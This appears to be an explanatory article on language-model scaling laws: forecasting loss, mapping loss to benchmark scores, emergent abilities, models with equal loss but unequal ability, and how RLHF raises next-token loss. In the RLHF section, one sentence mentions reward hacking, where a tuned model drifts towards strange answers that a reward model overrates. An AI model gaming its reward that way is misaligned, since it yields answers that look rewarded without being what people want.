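The last column applies each set of constants to Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted losses are close, but Chinchilla is 0.23 nats per token above the floor on the original fit and only 0.16 above it on the refit. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also changes, from about 70 with the original constants to about 20 with the refit, which is the ratio the Chinchilla team used.

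With the corrected constants, halving the size term takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

Similar power laws still work for much larger models. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) forecast the loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. They took the law for the final loss from Microsoft, and got the shape of the training curve from a series of smaller models and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints (copies saved during training). The forecast extrapolated over a factor of about 130 in compute, and the final loss was within 0.3% of it. They made the forecast after the run finished, so it is a weaker test than a prediction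 made in advance.

A 1% error in loss is also larger than it sounds, because on the corrected Chinchilla curve, near Chinchilla's own size, lowering the loss by 1% takes about twice the compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor fitting, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on an artificial dataset, two fits with errors within 1% of the lowest possible still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75. A forecaster can therefore predict the next model's loss fairly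 well and still have little idea how much compute a much lower loss would take.

### From loss to an average score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed a widely used formula for the second step. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web datasets. They then compared each model's loss on C4, a standard collection of web text, with its average error rate over 17 tasks. As loss fell, the average error fell along an exponential curve:

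error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate that a model approaches when its loss is very high. The constant k sets how much the error falls as loss decreases, and γ sets how quickly it falls. In terms of perplexity, the error is ε minus k divided by perplexity to the power γ.

The table below applies the two steps in sequence. The losses are calculated using the corrected Chinchilla constants, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The constants for the second step (ε = 0.8, k = 2.5, γ = 1) are invented for illustration.

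| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Predicted average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 60.1% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.17 | 51.5% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 45.3% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.82 | 39.4% |

Going from the first model to the second takes 49 times the compute and reduces error by 8.6 points. The next step takes 100 times the compute and reduces error by 6.2 points.

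As the last row shows, the law predicts an error of at least 39.4% however large the model, because loss cannot fall below E. With the original Chinchilla value of E, the minimum would be 34.0%. The best possible exam score therefore changes by more than five percentage points depending on the estimate of the entropy of web text, though the two have no obvious connection. The formula is probably more reliable for predicting the scores of the next few models than for finding the highest achievable score.

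Gadre and colleagues predicted task error in two steps, first predicting a model's loss and then predicting its error from that loss. This worked well over a moderate distance. Using runs that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point. The second step needed more data than the first, taking about 1,000 hours of GPU time compared with 100. Even so, they fitted its three constants to only six models. They also chose the 17 tasks from a pool of 46, keeping those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance. This removed the tasks that small models could not yet do at all. Gadre and colleagues also say that individual tasks can be hard to predict.

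*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress text. Meta's Llama 3 team forecast the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, rather than general loss, and converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. In their "ladder" method, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues train a series of small models, extrapolate the probability of the correct answer, and convert that to a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that the ladder fits well, but only for tests in which the model ranks fixed options. They point out that it is unclear which probability to extrapolate when the model has to write a working program.

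### Scores that stay at chance until loss is low enough

A smooth curve from loss to task score does not help with prediction if the score has not started to change. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. By this definition, extrapolating from the scores of smaller models cannot predict an emergent ability.

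Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether loss explains these jumps better than model size does. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and nearly the same design. The three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They evaluated checkpoints saved during training on 12 tasks, six in English and six in Chinese.

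On eight of the tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense completion, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.947 to −0.996. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger model with the same loss.

The other four tasks were English and Chinese versions of a broad exam (MMLU and C-Eval) and of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these never rose clearly above chance on these tasks. Their MMLU scores stayed at about 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, so a forecaster who had only those models would have had no sign that scores would later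 rise.

This result also explains the earlier findings about size. When models are trained on the same amount of text, loss falls steadily as they grow, so a threshold in loss appears as a threshold in model size.

Critics of emergence had argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues repeated the two exams with continuous measures and still found the threshold. One of these measures was the Brier score, the summed squared error of the probabilities given to the options, where lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model that puts 0.7 on one option at random and 0.1 on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. It can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning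 any answers.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 2.2 applies only to models with this tokenizer and training text. They suggest that scores on the four tasks start to improve late because the tasks are harder, but they do not explain why such different tasks should share a threshold. They also do not claim that there must be further thresholds at lower loss.

### The probabilities of the wrong answers

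Even above chance, a score can change in ways that loss does not predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced one cause for multiple-choice tests, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. Such a test usually counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong option. The score therefore depends on the wrong options' probabilities as well, while loss on the right answer depends only on the right option's probability.

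The table shows four invented models answering the same question.

| Model | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Loss on the right option (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | Wrong |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | Correct |

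Models A and B have the same loss, but only A answers correctly. Model D also answers correctly, even though it has the highest loss of the four, while C has the lowest loss and answers incorrectly. A model is guaranteed to answer correctly only if it assigns the right option a probability above 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each stage of scoring weakens the correlation between training compute and a model's score on a question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities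 of the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the differences between questions need not cancel out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one, and nothing makes the gains and losses balance. They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models improve, plausibly because a better model also learns what kind of answer the question calls for, and a good wrong option is of that kind. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

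Average loss on web pages also does not measure a model's loss on the exam's answers. Du and colleagues note that a model may have seen nothing resembling a given question. A forecast based on general loss therefore has to estimate the loss on the right answer from the loss on web text, and then estimate how the right answer's probability compares with those of the competing answers.

### How often a smooth curve fits

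Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, which is the kind of trend a forecaster can extend. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend.

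The percentage depends on this collection of models and tasks. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the tasks included puzzles that such models could barely do, so larger models might show a trend on some of the tasks that showed none here. A narrow range of losses can also hide a real trend. Lourie and colleagues saw no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in a separate set of models from the DataDecide project. The trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' data, which covered a wider range of losses.

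Their other findings do not depend on the count. One is that measuring loss on different text can change which training data looks better, even though the models and their answers stay the same. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, models trained on C4 and models trained on another web collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change of text reversed which training data looked better.

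The relationship between loss and task scores also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores fluctuated as loss changed in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two projects differed in several ways, including the number of answer options per question. A laboratory therefore can't rely on another group's curve, even for a benchmark with the same name.

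*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by Lourie, Hu, Cho and others, argues that no simple family of curves can describe every way task scores change, since some keep rising, some level off and some fall.

### Predicting scores without going through loss

If the second step is weak, a forecaster can try to do without it. Some earlier work had already plotted scores directly against training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites David Owen's 2024 study as the model for fitting an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of compute. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tested a simpler direct law in 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens:

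−ln Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute. Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Suppose Q is 0.30 after 10^20 operations and 0.50 after 10^21. Then −ln Q falls from 1.20 to 0.69, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.58. The next two tenfold increases should bring Q to 0.67 and 0.79. On a test with four options, a Q of 0.67 is a raw accuracy of 75%.

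The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct law's predictions were off by 2.0% of the true score on average, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method, which used the negative log-likelihood as an intermediate step. The 2.0% figure may understate the direct law's error. Across all twelve benchmarks in the same paper, its average error was 4.7%, with 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

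Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors for the two-step method's poor result. In the worked example above, overestimating the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 2% adds about 1.3 points to its predicted error, even if the second curve is exact. A good fit to the small models does not prevent this. On ARC Challenge, one two-step curve fit the small runs more closely than a direct formula did but predicted the larger runs less well.

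Two other comparisons also count against using loss as an intermediate step in predicting scores. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model and found that going through loss underestimated its scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used the first 80,000 training steps of a model to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million. In one example, the typical error was 9 percentage points for Gadre and colleagues' curve and 0.3 for a predictor built for the task.

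Loss is still informative. In the Apple experiments, several loss-like measures tracked accuracy closely, with each fitted curve explaining more than 95% of the variation. The direct law applies only to one training recipe with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues extended it to other ratios by replacing compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, and the average error on a different set of held-out runs was 6.4%. A compute figure is also the same whether the training data is good or bad. Loss reflects some of the benefit of better data or a better design, so it remains useful for comparing models that differ in these ways.

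### When the mapping can be trusted

Forecasts of an average score can be accurate even when forecasts for single tasks are poor, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecast is typically off by 8 points on each of 17 tasks, and the errors are independent. The forecast of the average will then typically be off by only 8/√17, or 1.9 points. This is probably much of the reason why Gadre and colleagues could predict an average to within a point across a twentyfold gap in compute, while the same kind of curve missed a single benchmark by 9 points across an eighteenfold gap in training steps. An accurate forecast of the average is therefore no evidence that the forecast for any one task is accurate, and it is little help to a developer who needs to know whether a model will have a particular ability, such as finding security flaws.

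Averaging across tasks cannot remove an error that affects many of them at once. Krajewski and colleagues trained some models on C4 alone, which has little of the code and mathematics found in their main mixture. These models' scores on general questions still followed the direct law, but they performed at chance on code and mathematics. A curve fitted to models trained on one mixture would have been badly wrong about code and mathematics scores for models trained on the other, however many of those tasks were averaged.

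The mapping is most reliable when the small and large models share their data, tokenizer and design, their loss is measured on the same text, and the small models already score clearly above chance on the tasks. If the data, tokenizer or design differs, two models can have the same loss but different abilities. The size of the extrapolation also matters, and most of the successful predictions of task scores described here cover compute increases of about 20 times or less. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, but it extrapolated the pass rate directly instead of predicting it from loss.

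A laboratory can test these conditions on models it has already trained. It can fit both curves without the largest of those models, predict that model's score, and compare the prediction with the actual score. If the prediction is wrong, there is little reason to trust the same method for a model 20 times larger. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because a flat line will predict the score correctly on any task where every trained model is still at chance.

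## Base models with equal loss and unequal ability

To choose between two model designs, a laboratory usually trains both on the same text and keeps the one with the lower loss. This method relies on base models with equal loss having equal ability, which is usually close to true when the training data is the same. The known exceptions mostly involve reasoning.

### The case that loss is enough

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran the broadest test of the assumption. They compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. When one loss is plotted against the other, the checkpoints of one kind of model fall along a curve. They then changed one factor at a time, such as the training text, tokenizer, architecture or model size, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the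 old curve.

Changing the training text shifted the curve a long way, while the other changes barely moved it. The small effect of architecture surprised the researchers, because they had compared Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, a recurrent model. The table shows six of the models, each with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion training tokens. All losses are in nats per token.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on that text | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on correct answers |
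|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Models that share training text have the same loss on it, and their losses on correct answers differ by at most 0.16 nats. Changing the training data has a much larger effect. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational value) and on C4 predict general text about equally well, but their losses on correct answers differ by 0.87 nats. The two models trained on the Pile predict general text best but do worse on the correct answers than the FineWeb-Edu models.

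Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this regularity the perplexity-capability correspondence: when the pretraining data is fixed, models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities. The correspondence can hold even if a score jumps or reverses as loss falls, which makes the score hard to forecast. If the correspondence holds, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute, and a researcher can choose that design without forecasting any benchmark.

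Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. They trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. On several easy tests, including school science questions, both versions showed the same trend between loss and accuracy.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) also found this pattern when training with limited data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, they trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of one text collection, and stretched the samples by repeating them or adding paraphrases written by another model. With either method, average accuracy on five tests followed the same curve against loss on unseen text, measured in bits per byte. The same was true of bits per byte on the reference answers to mathematics, trivia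 and programming questions.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and undemanding tests. Qin and colleagues used loss on the reference answers for the harder benchmarks because accuracy was close to chance. Their models also all share one architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never scored above chance on the harder school science questions, although their loss on the answers followed the curve. These results show that models with equal loss assign about the same probability to the right answers. They are weaker evidence that larger models with equal loss would solve the same problems.

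### Why changing the data breaks the link

The curves in these experiments follow a formula from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 528 models on six datasets, some of them all code and others with almost none, and found that a model's loss on new text depends on its loss on its training text as follows:

loss on new text ≈ K × (loss on training text − E₀)^κ + E₁

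E₀ is the irreducible loss of the training text. E₁ is the loss on the new text of a model that has reached E₀ on the training text. The fitted constants K and κ set how quickly loss on the new text falls as loss on the training text falls. Curves fitted to small runs predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times the compute.

E₁ is the main reason that the training data matters. Suppose one model is trained on web pages alone and another on web pages and program code. Both have a loss of 2.3 on web pages, where the irreducible loss is 1.8, and for both K is 0.8 and κ is 1. E₁, the loss on code that would remain if a model predicted its training text perfectly, is 2.0 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. The formula then gives losses on code of 2.4 and 1.3.

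In the real experiments, the curve relating web-text loss to code loss also flattened as web-text loss fell. When a model already predicts English well, predicting it even better improves its performance on code only slightly.

The same thing can happen within a single training run, because developers often switch to a different mixture of text partway through. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that loss fell and benchmark scores rose together in the first stage of training. In the second stage, which used a new mixture, lower final training losses came with worse scores. The report suggests that the new mixture matched the benchmarks poorly.

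### Adding parameters without adding computation

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest exception when the data is held fixed. Each of their layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts gives the model more parameters while the computation per token stays about the same. A model is sparser when it uses a smaller share of its experts for each token.

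*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. Every model was trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about two thirds of them mathematics and science. As the researchers added experts, loss kept falling on both the training text and held-out text, and scores on trivia questions and common-sense completion kept rising.

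On school mathematics, by contrast, loss on the reference answers first fell and then rose as the models grew, and accuracy on GSM8K could fall too. Beyond that point, models that predicted text better did worse at mathematics. When two models had the same training loss, the one that used more experts per token did better. Programming tests showed a similar pattern in models trained on a second dataset, which was mostly Python code.

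Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning may need more computation per token, which adding inactive experts doesn't provide. And when the amount of training text is fixed, adding experts leaves each one less to learn from. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters, which for 125 billion tokens means a model of about 6 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold with more training text, which might let larger and sparser models catch up. But neither a majority vote over 128 answers per question nor reinforcement learning on mathematics problems removed the drop in scores.

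In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect in their own mixture-of-experts models. Errors on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge tracked pretraining loss closely, regardless of how sparse the model was. But on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse at equal loss. They suspect that sparser models do too little computation per token. In support of this, mixture-of-experts models gained more from writing out their reasoning than ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters did.

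The two studies agree that knowledge and common sense follow loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, many of them about common sense or school knowledge, so they would probably have missed a problem confined to worked mathematics. The studies conflict on the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it had no effect on the curve, while Nakamura and colleagues produced a gap between memory and reasoning by changing the learning rate alone.

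### Memory and reasoning

A model can lower its loss by memorizing more names and facts or by inferring more from the preceding text, and the average loss does not show which it did. Storing facts takes parameters, while inferring things takes successive steps of computation, and a network's depth (its number of layers) limits how many it can perform for each token.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, added depth without adding parameters by running the same layers several times in a loop. On artificial arithmetic problems, which needed depth but very little storage, a one-layer model got 24.5% right. With its layer looped eight times, it got 73.2%, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model with eight times the parameters.

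They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile and compared an ordinary 24-layer model with looped models that used the same computation per token. The looped models had higher perplexity and remembered fewer facts, but they came close to the ordinary model on reasoning tests and sometimes beat it. A 12-layer model run twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary model. *LoopFormer* (2026) reports that a later looped design also came close to ordinary models on reasoning but had higher perplexity.

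Even without loops, a model's depth and the way it is built up can matter. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) describes stacking, which starts with a shallow model and adds layers during training, initialized from the existing ones. At the same held-out loss, a 1-billion-parameter stacked model did better than an ordinary one on word problems and on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 layers to one with 256 layers half as wide, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The two are about the same size, because a layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width. The wider model had clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on benchmarks.

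These experiments suggest that loss is probably a good guide to ability among designs that balance storage and computation in a similar way, and a worse one between designs that do not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba and Llama models have nearly the same number of parameters and use all of them for every token, so storage and computation grew together when they made a model larger. Mixture-of-experts and looped models change one without the other.

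### The effect of the optimizer

The optimizer adjusts a model's parameters in response to training errors. Many parameter settings give the same loss, and an optimizer reaches some of them more often than others, a tendency known as its implicit bias.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks. They used artificial text whose true probabilities they knew, so they could train models until the loss was almost equal to the text's entropy. Further training still improved performance on other tasks, though the loss no longer fell. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and normally trained models did better than models deliberately trained to transfer badly. The better models were at flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly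 raise the loss.

Most of these models fill in missing words, and the researchers measured ability by training a classifier on top of each one. Two models that both assign the true probabilities make identical predictions, so they can differ only in their internal features, which a classifier can use. The experiment therefore shows a difference that appears after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds a similar effect for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Two base models can give different answers only if their probabilities differ somewhere.

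Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Nexus* that base models with equal loss can differ in ability. Their method, also called Nexus, works alongside a standard optimizer, usually AdamW. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Each source has its own minimum, the nearest parameter setting at which loss on that source is lowest. Training on all the sources together stops at a compromise between these minima. The minima may lie close together or far apart around that compromise, and the average loss can be the same in both cases.

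The researchers argue that closer minima help on new tasks. In their simplest model, loss on each source rises with the squared distance from that source's minimum, with a steepness of a. Training stops at the average of the K minima. Suppose that the minima have a variance of σ² and that a new task's minimum comes from the same distribution. The compromise has already adapted to the K training sources but not to the new task, so on average

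new-task loss − training loss = a × σ² / K

With a = 1 and 10 sources, reducing the variance from 1.0 to 0.2 lowers the expected gap from 0.10 to 0.02, even if the training loss doesn't change.

To bring the minima together, Nexus takes a small step on one batch of text, measures the next batch's gradient (the direction that changes its loss fastest) at the new position, and repeats this over several batches. It then passes the total movement to the main optimizer. On average, this favours parameters at which the gradients from different sources are similar. The table shows results for models with 3 billion parameters. The cosine schedule is a different way of reducing the learning rate over the run.

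| Training run | Loss, AdamW | Loss, Nexus | GSM8K, AdamW | GSM8K, Nexus | Average of eight benchmarks, AdamW | Average of eight benchmarks, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1.606 | 1.602 | 44% | 59% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.591 | 1.588 | 54% | 62% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Cosine schedule | 1.526 | 1.528 | 60% | 59% | 41.0% | 43.4% |

The most striking result, a 15-point gain on GSM8K, shrinks to 8 points with more training and disappears under the cosine schedule. The average gain of 2.4 to 3.7 points appeared in all three runs, so it is better evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability.

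The evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker. Nexus reduced the distance from the trained model to the nearest GSM8K minimum by only 2.7%, and most other distances changed by less than 1%. On GSM8K, the benchmark with the largest gain, the similarity between the pretraining and task gradients was slightly lower with Nexus than without it. The formula also assumes that benchmarks resemble random draws from the training sources.

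An experiment suggests that Nexus works partly by improving performance on subjects that are scarce in the training data. When the share of mathematics rose from 10% to 70%, the gain from Nexus shrank on mathematics and grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points on general knowledge. This resembles the effect of changing the data mixture, which is already known to change what a model can do at a given loss.

Most optimizer changes don't have this effect. Chen and colleagues found that Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats and raised the average score by 2.3 points. Its checkpoints lay on almost the same curve as AdamW's, so Muon improved the model by lowering its loss. Nexus does not yet work well with Muon.

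### How large the exceptions are

In the Nexus experiments, going from a 1-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW to a 3-billion-parameter one lowered the loss from 1.826 to 1.606 and raised the average score from 21.9% to 37.1%. Nexus added 3.2 points in the main run, which is about a fifth of the gain from the larger model and more than three times the 0.9 points that AdamW gained from twice as many training tokens. A difference in ability between models with equal loss can therefore be small compared with the gain from a larger model and still matter a great deal to a laboratory choosing between two training methods.

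In the same experiments, the larger model, Muon and the cosine schedule each raised the average score by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points for every 0.01 nats of lower loss. At that rate, matching the gain from Nexus would take a loss reduction of about 0.04 to 0.07 nats. If two models trained on the same data differ in loss by 0.2 nats, the one with the lower loss is very likely to be better on average. A difference of 0.02 nats is much less informative, particularly if the models use different designs or optimizers.

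Some apparent exceptions are noise. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score of the model trained with AdamW fell from 32.8% to 23.4% after twice as much training, although its loss improved. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) dropped five of its ten tests because its 150-million-parameter models showed no useful differences on them. On the other five, all seven models trained with altered copies of the text beat the baseline, but their ranking by accuracy differed slightly from their ranking by loss.

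The mixture-of-experts result is harder to dismiss, because Nakamura and colleagues saw it on several benchmarks and models with lower pretraining loss could do worse. It is also the most relevant to current practice, since many leading models use this design. In that study, loss on the reference solutions to mathematics problems rose when ability fell. With Nexus, loss on benchmark answers fell by about 0.03 nats on average while pretraining loss hardly changed. Loss on reference answers therefore reflects much of the difference in ability that pretraining loss misses, though not all of it. Under the cosine schedule, Nexus lowered the loss on GSM8K answers by 0.043 nats without improving accuracy.

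## What preference tuning does to next-token loss

Preference tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting text, even when people like its answers better. Its loss can rise by more than the gap between two sizes of base model. Much of this increase follows from what the training optimizes, and a short derivation shows which texts the loss should rise on and which it should fall on.

### How RLHF works

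According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, RLHF starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. This model normally becomes the reference model.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the remaining steps. Given a prompt such as "Please suggest a drink", the model writes two answers, perhaps one suggesting coffee and one suggesting tea, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The scores predict people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

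P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The reward model's training loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the choice people made. This loss is also a cross-entropy, but it is computed over choices between answers instead of over tokens.

In the last step, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to maximize

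average reward − b × KL(tuned, ref)

The average is over answers the tuned model writes. KL(tuned, ref) is the average of ln tuned(y) − ln ref(y) over the same answers, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the frozen reference model as an anchor against this kind of reward hacking.

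This objective doesn't reward the model for predicting text that someone else wrote. The penalty also gives only limited protection against a rise in loss, because it uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the loss. Suppose the reference model has 100 equally likely answers, and the tuned model drops 50 of them and doubles the probability of the rest. The KL divergence in the penalty is only 0.69 nats for the entire answer, because the tuned model never produces the answers it dropped. But if a dropped answer appears in a test text, the tuned model's loss on it is infinite.

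### Which texts become harder to predict

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let Z be the sum of ref(y) × e^(r(y)/b) over all possible answers. Dividing ref(y) × e^(r(y)/b) by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1, which we can call target(y). The objective then becomes

average reward − b × KL(tuned, ref) = b × ln Z − b × KL(tuned, target)

Z does not depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the tuned model equals the target:

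tuned(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/b) / Z

RLHF at its optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales. It cannot produce an answer to which the reference model gives no probability at all. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the change in loss on the whole answer:

loss after tuning − loss before tuning = ln Z − r(y)/b

For a collection of answers, the average change in loss is ln Z − (average reward / b). Loss falls on answers with a reward above b × ln Z and rises on those with a reward below it. This threshold lies between the reference model's average reward and the highest reward any answer can get. As the penalty weakens, the threshold moves towards the highest reward, so loss falls on fewer answers.

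If the text follows the reference model's probabilities, the average change in loss equals KL(ref, tuned). This cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every answer has the same reward. So if the reference model already predicted some text as well as possible, any preference tuning that changes its answers must raise the loss on that text. Real text follows the reference model's probabilities only approximately, but the match is closer when the model is better at prediction.

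### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the preferred answer has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and b is 0.5. The factors are e² = 7.39 and 1, so Z is 4.19 and the tuned probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.881. On text that gives each answer half the time, the loss rises from 0.693 to 1.127 nats. On text that gives the preferred answer 90% of the time, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.327 nats.

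| Penalty strength b | Probability of preferred answer | Loss on 50/50 text | Loss on 90/10 text | Loss on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.813 | 0.413 | 0.582 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.127 | 0.327 | 0.365 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 2.507 | 0.507 | 0.040 |

With b at 0.5, tuning lowers the loss only on text that gives the preferred answer more than 71.7% of the time. Weakening the penalty to b = 0.2 gives a higher loss than b = 0.5 even on text that gives the preferred answer 90% of the time, because the model becomes far more certain of that answer than a 90% frequency justifies.

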